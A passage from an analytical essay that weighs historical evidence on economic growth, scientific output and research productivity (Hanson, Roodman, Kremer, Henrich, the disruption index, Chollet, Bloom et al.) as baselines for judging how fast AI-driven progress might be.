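These figures are very uncertain because they depend on the choice of model. Hanson also fitted a simple sum of four exponentials, which has the same number of adjustable parameters as his preferred model and matches the data almost as well (an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7%). It splits the industrial period into a mode that doubles every 58 years and another that doubles every 15. Repeating the forecast with this model gives a doubling time for the next mode of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. The simple sum also did better when Hanson tested both models on older data. Fitted to the record up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold growth. Output actually grew 37-fold.

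More recent growth has also been slower than in the preferred model. The model's formula puts the economy's growth rate at the average of two modes' growth rates in the year when the modes are equally large, which gives about 5.5% for 2020. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a rate of 3.6% a year.

### Roodman's random histories

Wars, plagues and lucky inventions have pushed growth off any smooth curve, and a shock in one century affects the next. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, built this into a model of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving out the random shocks, his equation is

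growth rate = c × (output)^B,

where c is a constant. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if B is 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. Any value above 0 leads to infinite output in finite time. Roodman's estimate of B is about 0.55, so that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by almost half.

He simulated 10,000 futures from 2019 onwards, and practically all of them reached infinity, with a median date of 2047 and a 95% range of 16 years either way. He had hoped that randomness would make infinity merely possible.

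Roodman did not take this as a literal forecast. The equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that spreads around the world instantly, but real inventions take time to adopt. When he added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that this kind of growth is unstable and could end in a spike or a crash.

He also tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and comparing the next observation with simulated outcomes. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulations that started in 1700. The observations for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and the four since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, the observations would be spread evenly across the percentiles. Growth therefore sped up more abruptly in the nineteenth century than the model predicts, and has been slower and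 steadier since. The research group AI Impacts also found, in *Historical economic growth trends*, that the last half-century lagged far behind the long-run trend.

### Can the ancient data tell a curve from a jump?

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, made the strongest case against smooth acceleration in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found almost no evidence that the Industrial Revolution continued a trend thousands of years old. A one-off change in the growth rate fits the data at least as well. He also thought that Kremer's model overstates innovation's role in premodern growth.

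The acceleration in Kremer's data depends on his population estimate for the year 1. His main series has 170 million people in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average annual growth rose from 0.037% in the ten thousand years before the year 1 to 0.061% in the fifteen centuries after it. But his appendix also reproduces estimates by the demographer John Durand, whose range for the year 1 has a midpoint of 300 million. Even a smaller correction, to 255 million, would turn the acceleration into a slowdown, from 0.042% to 0.034%, with the 1500 figure unchanged.

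Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted much of this in a reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the figures for the first 1,500 years AD are too noisy to use, but argued that discarding them mostly returns people to their prior beliefs. He added that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, where the data are better, and that three separate exponentials fit that period badly. A model with more adjustable parameters should also fit better automatically, so its fit is weaker evidence. Roodman, commenting on the same essay, objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any B above 0 gives faster-than-exponential growth. He was open to the idea that growth speeds up in episodes, but pointed out that this is no more reassuring, because if each of Hanson's modes leads to a faster one, the next doubling time might be weeks and the one after that seconds.

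Garfinkel is right about the ancient data, and statistics cannot recover information the data never contained. But in every version of the figures, average growth before 1500 was below 0.1% a year, and modern growth has been dozens of times faster. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky treats that contrast as undisputed and notes that either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode could explain it. The record shows that the growth rate of human abilities can rise enormously, but it contains only two poorly measured examples, too few to say how large or sudden another rise would be.

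### Do larger groups solve problems better?

Comparing smaller groups helps test whether larger populations cause progress or merely accompany it, which world totals can't show. According to the collective-brain hypothesis, a society's techniques depend on how many people learn from one another. Someone in a large, well-connected group usually improves on the best existing method and others copy the improvement, while skills can decline in a small, isolated group.

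Tasmania is the standard example. Rising seas cut it off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and when Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 people had a toolkit of only about 24 items. Mainland Aboriginal Australians had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, fishing spears and sewn bark canoes. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argued that the Tasmanians had lost some of their techniques. At one cave site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but by 4,000 years ago there was only one for every fifteen. Bone tools had vanished from the record by about 3,500 years ago.

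In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or experiment. With N learners, the average skill changes in each round of copying by

−a + b × (0.577 + ln N),

where a is the typical loss in copying and b is the amount by which copies vary. Take a hard skill, with a = 8 and b = 1. Among 4,000 learners the change is +0.9, so the skill improves. Henrich put the number of Tasmanian learners for a given craft at about 800, and for them the change is −0.7, so the skill decays until people switch to something easier. A simple skill with a = 5 improves in both groups, which could explain why Tasmanian stone tools got slightly better while other tools disappeared.

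Henrich's model uses the logarithm of the number of learners, so going from 1,000 learners to 2,000 adds as much to each round of copying as going from one million to two million. In Kremer's model, by contrast, doubling the population always doubles the growth rate of technology. If Henrich's mechanism were the main benefit of a larger population, fairly small societies would already have much of that benefit.

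In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected both the model and its main example, Tasmania. They wrote that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians still wove baskets and built seaworthy canoes, which are harder to make. They also cited field studies in which children in small societies learn mainly from their parents. If people copy only a parent, group size has no effect on skill.

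Henrich also modeled learners who sometimes copy a parent and otherwise copy the most skilled person. In that case skills change more slowly, but the group size at which they start to decay stays the same. The dispute is therefore about whether people seek out experts at all. One study in Fiji found that people do so for fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants, while research elsewhere found other habits.

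Comparisons between societies give mixed results on whether larger populations have more tools. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten Oceanic societies. The smallest, Malekula, had 1,100 people and 13 kinds of tool, and the largest, Hawaii, had 275,000 people and 71 kinds. Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula and about five and a half times as many kinds of tool, or roughly 24% more for each doubling of population. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* also reports that larger populations had more tools, and more parts per toolkit, in a sample of 45 farming and herding societies, even after adjusting for the risk that food supplies fail.

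Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one other explanation for differences in toolkits. Only two found an effect of population, and four of the others found that toolkits were related only to environmental risk. For instance, *Tool use as adaptation* describes a study of North American hunter-gatherers in which groups in riskier environments had richer toolkits. In reply to an earlier negative result, Kline and Boyd argued that a group's headcount is misleading if the group trades and intermarries with its neighbours, because it learns from them too.

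Both positive studies are of food producers, while most of the negative ones include hunter-gatherers. Specialisation may explain this difference, and Vaesen and colleagues raise it as a problem for the two positive results. A large farming society can support full-time blacksmiths and carpenters, who practise more and so master harder crafts. A larger population would then still help with problem-solving, but through the division of labour instead of better copying.

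Laboratory experiments can vary group size directly. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had men play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, after showing them how to make a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net. Players could see how well others in the group had done and copy them. In larger groups, the designs deteriorated less and improved more often, and both tools were more likely to survive.

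An experiment with paper planes had the opposite result. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, each new generation of participants saw planes made by one, two or four people from the generation before. Of these groups, only those who saw a single plane improved their flight distances, by about as much as people who practised alone. The researchers suspected that seeing several designs at once overloaded people's memory. Derex and Boyd (2016) also found a benefit from limited contact. Groups of six developed more complex solutions when only some members could see each other's work, because the subgroups explored different approaches and could later combine them.

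Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) studied why some groups perform better than others of similar size. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest, and a single statistical factor explained about 43% of the differences in performance in the first of their two studies. This factor was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members or the intelligence of its highest-scoring member. It was higher in groups whose members were better at reading other people's emotions and took turns speaking more equally. A rise in individual test scores might therefore do little for groups that work together badly.

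Good evidence supports some benefit from having more people, but not Kremer's assumption that twice as many people produce twice as much progress. The experiments last for hours and use small groups, so they can't establish what happens among millions of people with libraries and specialised professions.

### World output as a measure of ability

In his growth paper, Hanson argues for using economic output to measure what people can do together. When better techniques mostly led to more people, population was a reasonable proxy for human abilities. Now that better techniques mostly lead to more wealth, total output is a better proxy. Output also has a true zero, unlike test scores.

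For the distant past, output estimates add almost nothing to the population figures, so their growth rates are essentially population growth rates. Roodman's series begins at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year.

Modern output is a separate measurement, but it can rise without any gain in problem-solving ability. A country can produce more without new ideas by saving more and building more factories of a familiar type. Poor countries can also grow quickly by adopting existing methods. Kremer gives the example of Belgium, which is rich because its people and institutions can use technology from around the world, although Belgians invented little of it.

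Output figures can also understate growth in ability. A vaccine or a free online encyclopaedia may improve people's abilities far more than its price reflects. And if new ideas become harder to find, even steady growth in output requires growing ability, which the output figures would not show.

The baseline also depends on whether growth is measured in total output or output per person. Twice as many equally skilled people produce roughly twice as much, even if none of them can solve a problem that was too hard before. Output per person leaves out this effect. It grows about 2% a year in the leading economies, while total world output grew 3.6% a year from 2000 to 2019. Per-person growth is the better comparison for improvements in a single AI system, while growth in total output is fairer for a population of AI systems, whose numbers can also grow.

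## The growth of the scientific record

Scientific papers record attempts to solve new problems more directly than economic output does, and they go back to the 1660s. In the mid-twentieth century, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued that the scientific literature grows exponentially. He expected growth to level off eventually as science ran short of people and money.

Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, tested both ideas on four large databases of publications. They added up everything published until each year, ending in 2018, and looked for dates at which the growth rate changed. The four main periods were these:

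| Period | Annual growth | Continuous growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.9% | 2.8% a year | 24.5 years |
| 1815–1881 | 5.6% | 5.5% a year | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.8% | 3.7% a year | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.1% | 5.0% a year | 14.0 years |

A single exponential curve for the whole period grows by 4.1% a year, doubling every 17.3 years. It fits the total better than a curve that levels off, so Price's slowdown had not arrived by 2018. But the literature grew fastest during the Industrial Revolution, so it hasn't steadily accelerated either. The older figures are less certain because the researchers had to fill gaps in the data with statistical estimates. Web of Science, for instance, starts in 1900.

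Science has also grown faster than the economy. In Britain, publications have grown by about 5% a year since 1780, while the economy grew by about 3% a year over a similar period, even before adjusting for inflation.

### What a paper count leaves out

A paper that reports a minor variation on an old experiment adds as much to the count of papers as one that reveals the structure of DNA. Scientists can also raise the count by splitting one study into several papers. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and cite a 2016 study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière of more than 40,000 scientists who began publishing between 1900 and 1998. After adjusting for the growing number of co-authors, Fanelli and Larivière found that the number of papers per scientist had not risen, and in most cases had fallen.

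The literature has therefore grown mainly because there are more scientists. The rate of 5% a year measures how fast the world's scientific activity has grown, which is a kind of collective ability, but it doesn't measure how much faster scientists solve problems. Hanson's doubling time of 15 years for "scientific progress" is close to the doubling time of the literature, so it may have the same weakness.

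### Measuring whether papers change their field

One way to look past the count is to ask what later scientists do with a paper. Park, Leahey and Funk (2021), in *The decline of disruptive science and technology*, which Nature published in 2023, used an index based on citations. For a given paper, they sorted the papers of the next five years into three groups:

- F papers cite it but none of the works in its reference list.
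- B papers cite both it and at least one of those works.
- R papers cite at least one of those works but not the paper itself.

The index is then

(F − B) / (F + B + R),

which runs from −1 to 1. If later authors cite a paper without its predecessors, it has presumably made them less relevant, and the index calls it disruptive. If they cite the predecessors too, it has consolidated existing knowledge.

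Suppose a paper has two references. Over the next five years, six papers cite it but neither reference, two cite both it and a reference, and two cite a reference but not the paper. The index is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA scores 0.62. A 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham, which used established theorems to calculate the behaviour of electrons, scores −0.22. Both papers led to Nobel Prizes.

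Between 1945 and 2010, the average score fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to 0 in the physical sciences. Patent scores fell similarly from 1980 to 2010. The language of paper titles also became less varied, and verbs such as "produce" and "determine" gave way to ones such as "improve" and "enhance".

The average can fall without progress declining, as the Kohn and Sham paper shows. Park and colleagues also found that the number of highly disruptive papers published each year stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew rapidly. If each of these disruptive papers counts equally, breakthroughs have accumulated at a steady pace. By 2010, the stock built up since 1945 would have been growing by about one sixty-fifth, or 1.5%, a year, and that percentage would keep falling.

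### Missing references and longer reference lists

The index is unreliable when a database is missing a paper's references. In the example above, all eight papers that cite the paper would then appear to cite none of its references, and the two that cite only a reference would drop out of the calculation. The score would rise from 0.4 to 8/8, or 1.

*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) found about 970,000 papers with a score of exactly 1 in the original data. A bug in the plotting software had hidden them from the charts of how scores were distributed, but they still counted towards the averages. Without the entries that scored 1, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. The critics then took random samples of such entries with no recorded references, using an open database called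 SciSciNet for the papers, and checked the original documents. They found that 93 of 100 papers and 98 of 100 patents did have references. Missing references are more common in the records of older works, which makes the past look more disruptive than it was.

The original team, Park, Leahey and Funk, replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They showed that SciSciNet was a poor substitute for Web of Science, the source of their main results. SciSciNet included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which rarely cite anything. Of the critics' 100 sampled papers, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had correct references there. When the team applied the critics' own statistical adjustment to the original data, the index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the difference between an average paper and a Nobel-winning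 one.

This is good evidence that missing references don't explain everything. But 0.082 is small next to the unadjusted falls of 0.36 and 0.48 in the physical and social sciences, so most of the decline is gone. The critics have softened their position. In the title of their comment, published in Nature in August 2026, they claim only that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. Vincent Ginis, who led the work, told Vrije Universiteit Brussel (2026) that almost all of the reported decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

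Longer reference lists cause a separate problem. Articles in Nature had an average of 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. As authors cite more, the works a paper cites collect more citations from unrelated papers. If 12 papers in the example, instead of two, cited only a reference, the score would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 (4/20), even though the citations to the paper itself would be unchanged.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, tested this by comparing two groups of articles in the journal PNAS, which began publishing some articles in a longer, online-only format in 2011. The online-only articles had 39% more references than the others but were otherwise similar, and their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero. The extra references accounted for the whole difference in scores. The researchers also simulated a literature,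 in which the average score stopped falling and began to rise once they froze the length of reference lists. Among 7.8 million real articles from 1995 to 2015, the trend in scores was negligible after adjustments.

*The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents* (Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023) reports a similar flaw in the patent data. The original data omitted citations to patents from before the dataset began, which again makes early patents look more disruptive.

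*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defends the finding that disruption has declined by listing 105 studies, most of which report a decline. Park, Leahey and Funk are among the co-authors, and many of the studies use the same index and overlapping databases, so they are far from 105 independent confirmations. The more useful studies don't rely on citations. One analysed the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Wu and colleagues also point out that the analysis of 1995 to 2015 starts after the steepest part of the decline. Some fields show the opposite trend, including AI research, where one study found rising disruption after 2014.

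The average disruptiveness of scientific work has probably declined modestly since 1945, but nobody has a trustworthy estimate of how much. Even a perfect estimate would describe the mix of scientific work rather than the amount of progress, so it couldn't supply a growth rate for the baseline.

### Chollet's argument that science is linear

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet used the history of science to argue against an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the number of scientists had doubled about every 50 years from 1500 to 1900 and had then grown roughly tenfold every 50 years. The later rate is 4.6% a year, close to that of the scientific literature. Computers had also become vastly faster. Yet he thought physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. He attributed this to discoveries in any field becoming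 exponentially harder, which cancels the exponential growth in resources and leaves linear progress.

He supported this with a small simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery has a random impact between 0 and 100 and requires a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and choose the remaining discoveries that give them the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

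Chollet called this an exponential decline, but in an exponential decline each researcher would achieve the same fraction of the previous one's impact. Here the second achieves 39% of the first's impact and the third 79% of the second's. The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, which rise roughly with the square root of the number of researchers. Under his assumptions, this pattern lasts until researchers have achieved about two-thirds of the field's total impact. Until then, quadrupling cumulative effort doubles cumulative impact. The simulation supports diminishing returns but not linear progress, because exponentially growing effort still produces exponential progress over this range, at half the rate.

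Chollet's model of a self-improving AI has the same difficulty. He assumed that each discovery the AI makes is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. If the fraction were one-half and the first discovery were worth 1, the total value of its discoveries could never exceed 2. The AI's speed depends on what it has learned so far, so it would level off while each new discovery added less, and progress would fall towards zero. Exponentially growing computing resources could keep progress linear, or do better if they grew fast enough. He also conceded that progress might look exponential at first if there were many big discoveries to make. The stagnation follows from his assumption of a fixed fraction, which his simulation doesn't justify.

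Chollet gave a less formal version in a later interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He said that science already improves itself by producing tools, such as computers and the internet, that speed up research. But removing one bottleneck exposes another. Newcomers have more to learn, larger communities spend more time communicating, and the cheap experiments have already been done. He expected the same kinds of bottlenecks to slow a self-improving AI, but called this an intuition, not a proof.

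### Asking scientists which discoveries mattered

Chollet had little data in 2012, but he later cited a 2018 survey in which the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare the importance of Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. Chollet argued that if science were advancing exponentially, the significance of each period's discoveries should rise exponentially too. He described the survey's result as flat across fields.

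Expert judgement avoids the problems with citations, but the Nobel Prize is a poor way to detect growth. Each field gets at most one prize a year, however many good discoveries its scientists make. If the number of important discoveries doubled and their typical importance stayed the same, the prize-winners might look only slightly better, because the committee would have more to choose from. Computer science, which barely existed a century ago, has no Nobel Prize of its own. There has also been less time for the importance of recent discoveries to become clear. The survey is reasonable evidence that the best individual discoveries haven't become dramatically more important despite a huge increase in the number of scientists, but it provides little evidence about the growth of scientific progress as a whole.

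### Replies from Yudkowsky and Crivello

In a 2017 essay, Chollet extended his claim to all self-improving systems, arguing that in practice they can't achieve exponential progress. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that a graph of world economic output refutes this on almost any timescale. He argued that economies do run into bottlenecks, but people look for ways around them and often succeed. One of Chollet's own examples, an investor whose returns earn further returns, is also a standard example of exponential growth.

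The entrepreneur Flo Crivello made a similar objection. Both world population and output per person have grown enormously, so population growth alone cannot explain the rise in output (Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*). Crivello added that change looks slow only on the scale of one human life. For most of history, someone who travelled a century into the future would have noticed hardly any difference.

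These replies refute the general claim but not the narrower one about science. Output per person can grow exponentially while scientific understanding does not, for instance if companies keep finding new uses for old discoveries. Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear. He blamed human bureaucracies, and did not expect a single unified AI to have the same trouble. He also noted that every new scientist has to learn everything from scratch, whereas an AI could copy what it knows. If he is right about the cause, the record of science is a poor guide to AI, but if discoveries are inherently getting harder, an AI would face the same difficulty. MIRI's reply offers no data to decide between these explanations.

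### Linear in what unit?

Before anyone can check whether progress is linear, they need to say what they are measuring. Imagine a medical scan that misses half as many tumours with each decade of research:

| Decade | Misses per 1,000 tumours | Extra tumours found per 1,000 | Halvings of the miss rate | Tumours per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 1 | 80 | 80 | 1 | 12.5 |
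| 2 | 40 | 120 | 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 20 | 140 | 3 | 50 |

For the same set of scans, progress slows if we count extra tumours found, is linear if we count halvings of the miss rate, and is exponential if we count tumours per miss. A patient might care most about the first measure, and an engineer about the last.

Chollet's remark that we didn't understand physics 50 times better in 1990 than in 1940 is hard to dispute, but it is unclear what even "twice as well" would mean, because understanding, like an IQ score, has no natural zero. People may also judge understanding on something like a logarithmic scale, on which exponential improvement feels linear. His claim about science as a whole is therefore neither right nor wrong until he names a unit, and the answer depends on which unit he picks. Economic output and the number of transistors on a chip have grown exponentially, while the yearly number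 of highly disruptive papers has stayed flat, if the index of disruptiveness is reliable.

Researchers can test his claim that difficulty rises without having a unit for science as a whole. They can pick one well-defined improvement, such as doubling the number of transistors on a chip, and measure how much work it takes each time, as the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues did in 2020.

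## How much progress a unit of research effort buys

To measure this, Bloom and colleagues needed a rule that relates the amount of research people do to the progress that results. Economists call this an idea production function.

### The idea production function

The usual version comes from a 1995 paper by Charles Jones. Progress depends on how much research people are doing and on how far the technology has already come:

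growth rate of A = θ × L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the technology, L is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ reflects how much effort is lost when people work in parallel, for instance when two laboratories race to make the same discovery. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles growth. If λ is 0.5, doubling growth takes four times the effort. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, ideas don't get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers can keep up exponential growth forever. If β is 1, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth once the technology has doubled, and if β is 3, they produce an eighth.

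Both sides of the earlier disagreement about Kremer's population model fit this equation. Kremer assumed that each invention raises technology by a fixed percentage, so his β is 0. In Jones's alternative, each invention adds a fixed amount, so β is 1.

Now suppose that research effort grows at a steady rate n, so that L^λ rises at the rate λ × n. Technology can keep growing at a constant rate g only if the difficulty, A^β, rises equally fast, at the rate β × g. Setting the two equal gives

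g = (λ / β) × n = r × n.

The ratio r is the returns to research effort. Technology growth slows when its rate is above r × n, because difficulty then rises faster than effort, and speeds up when its rate is below r × n, because effort then rises faster.

For example, if λ is 0.75 and β is 1.5, then r is 0.5. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 2% a year, and technology doubles about every 35 years. In that time effort quadruples, which multiplies L^λ by 2.8, and the doubling of technology also multiplies the difficulty by 2.8. If effort then stopped growing, technology growth would fall to 1% a year after 33 years and to 0.5% after a century.

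Over a long period of steady growth, r is also the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In Chollet's simulation of a field with 100 discoveries, quadrupling cumulative effort doubled cumulative impact, so r was 0.5 there too.

Two fields with the same r can respond very differently to a sudden surge of effort. Suppose r is 0.5 in both, but λ is 1 and β is 2 in the first, while λ is 0.25 and β is 0.5 in the second. A tenfold increase in effort would initially make progress ten times faster in the first field but only 1.8 times faster in the second. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) cites two relevant meta-analyses. One found weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. If both are right, β is small and λ is well below 1, so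 adding researchers who work in parallel speeds up progress much less than proportionally.

### Chips, crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, compared research effort with results in several parts of the American economy. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the research effort behind it. They usually measured effort as research spending divided by the earnings of highly educated workers. If a laboratory's budget doubles only because its scientists' pay has doubled, this measure stays the same. It also adjusts roughly for skill, since an unusually well-paid scientist counts as more than one researcher.

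Computer chips are the best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, the pace of Moore's law. By 2014, sustaining that pace took 18 times as many researchers as in 1971, so the average researcher contributed one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

The team compared yields per acre with research on corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat between 1969 and 2009. Yields rose fairly steadily, while research on better seeds grew 23-fold for corn and soybeans, about 11-fold for cotton and sixfold for wheat. Research grew less on a broader measure that includes work on weedkillers and pesticides. On that measure, research productivity still fell for corn, soybeans and wheat, but rose slightly for cotton.

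"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" first measures medical progress by the number of new drugs approved in the United States. Between 1970 and 2014, research effort rose about ninefold, while research productivity fell to about a fifth of its starting level, after partly recovering from a lower point in 2007. The paper also measures progress by years of life saved from cancer (1975 to 2006) and heart disease (1968 to 2011). For these, it measures effort by the number of publications or clinical trials on the disease. Publication counts are a poor measure of results, but here they are used only to measure work done. Research productivity fell in every version of this comparison, at rates from under 1% to about 10% a year.

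Economists measure technology across the whole economy by total factor productivity, the part of output that labour and capital don't account for. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose 23-fold while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, which is about 5% a year, or a halving every 14 years.

Bloom and colleagues also worked out the β that each case implies if λ is 1. Its inverse is then r.

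| Technology | Change in research productivity | Implied β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip, 1971–2014 | −6.8% a year | 0.2 | 5 |
| US total factor productivity, 1930–2015 | −5.1% a year | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% a year | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% a year | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% a year | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

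Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, yet r is more than fifteen times higher for chips. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while research effort rose only 18-fold. A forecaster therefore can't infer much about how fast a technology will improve from the fact that "ideas are getting harder to find" alone. The rate of improvement also depends on how fast research effort grows. World research effort increases by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025). At 5%, an r of 0.3 gives technological growth of 1.5% a year, and an r of 5 gives 25%.

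Part of the gap between chips and the economy comes from the choice of units. If a chip's usefulness grows only with the square root of its transistor count, r for usefulness is 2.5 instead of 5. The measure of research productivity also reflects a choice, since it treats constant percentage growth from a constant number of researchers as the normal case. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* comment on an early draft questioned that benchmark. Measured as transistors added to a chip per researcher, productivity in the semiconductor industry rose roughly 190,000-fold between 1971 and 2014. The percentage measure is still the right one for a baseline, because the aim is to compare growth rates.

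The general pattern seems robust. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 study by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the same method outside the United States and also found declines. The individual numbers are less certain. In an earlier draft, Bloom and colleagues estimated that the number of chip researchers had increased 75-fold. Over the same 43 years, that would mean effort grew by 10% a year instead of 6.7%. Dividing 35% by 10% gives an r of 3.5 instead of 5.2.

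### The burden of knowledge

Ideas might get harder to find because people have already found the easy ones. In 2009, the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who co-wrote the Bloom paper) proposed another cause, the "burden of knowledge". Newcomers to a field have to learn what their predecessors discovered before they can add to it, and the amount to learn keeps growing. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but specialists have to work in teams because none of them knows enough to finish a project alone. Consistent with this explanation, Jones found that over time inventors were older when they made their first invention and worked in larger teams.

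A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the burden of knowledge could explain. Suppose that researchers work until 65, and that over fifty years the age at which they make their first invention rises from 25 to 30. Their productive careers shrink from 40 years to 35, which lowers output per researcher by less than 0.3% a year. If the number of people needed for one invention also doubles over the fifty years, output per researcher falls by another 1.4% a year. Together these make up about a third of the 5% annual decline that Bloom and colleagues found for the economy, so the burden of knowledge could be an important cause without being the main one.

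It is also the part of the difficulty that an AI could largely avoid if, as Yudkowsky argued, it can copy what it knows.

### Is the effort measured correctly?

Bloom and colleagues looked for many more cases than they published. They wanted to include the price of light, which has an excellent long record, but improvements came from research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't tell which research to count.

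Erdil and colleagues describe several ways a measure of research effort can go wrong. It might omit help from neighbouring fields or from better equipment. It might also be too narrow or too broad, which matters a lot in a new field because a small group of specialists can grow much faster than the wider profession. Spending can overstate effort if a larger budget pays for less capable people. In an economic model by Ekerdt and Wu (2024), for example, research recruits people who are less suited to it as it expands, so the average researcher temporarily produces less even if ideas are no harder to find.

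A count of researchers also leaves out the capital they work with, such as laboratories and instruments. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated how easily American research could replace people with capital between 1968 and 2019, and found an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means the two are complements, so adding scientists without adding equipment yields less and less. If equipment did not keep pace with the number of scientists, the shortage explains some of the apparent decline in ideas per researcher.

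New product lines create a different problem by spreading researchers across more products. If an economy goes from 100 researchers improving ten products to 1,000 researchers improving 100 products, each product still has ten researchers and improves at the same speed. The economy therefore grows at the same rate with ten times as many researchers. Research productivity seems to have fallen by 90%, although no product has become harder to improve.

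This is why Bloom and colleagues studied chips and crops separately. Research effort on a single product can't be diluted by being spread across many products, yet research productivity still fell. However, following one product for decades can exaggerate how quickly ideas run out across the economy, because progress can continue in a different product. Candle makers eventually run out of ways to improve candles, but lighting keeps improving with the electric bulb. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole decline, since research productivity falls even faster in whole firms, by 8 to 10% a year, although firms can move from one product to another.

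### Are ideas harder to find, or growth?

In all of these cases, Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026; first version 2025), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues tried to observe ideas directly by counting patents. They linked patents to Census Bureau records for all American private firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They found the same puzzle in their data, since research spending had risen threefold since 1977 while the growth rate of sales per worker had stayed roughly flat. They then asked whether this was because research spending was producing fewer ideas per dollar or because ideas were producing less growth.

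The study found no breakdown in the link between research and ideas. The number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose overall between 1977 and 2017, though it fell among publicly listed companies, which many earlier studies had relied on. Counts that give more weight to frequently cited or "breakthrough" patents rose even for the listed companies. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.7% more. Once the study adjusted for research effort, patenting across all firms showed a clear decline in only two of 18 versions of the analysis.

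The link between ideas and growth also did not weaken. Firms whose stock of patents grew faster continued to have faster growth in sales per worker. But the growth that patents did not explain declined, especially after 2002.

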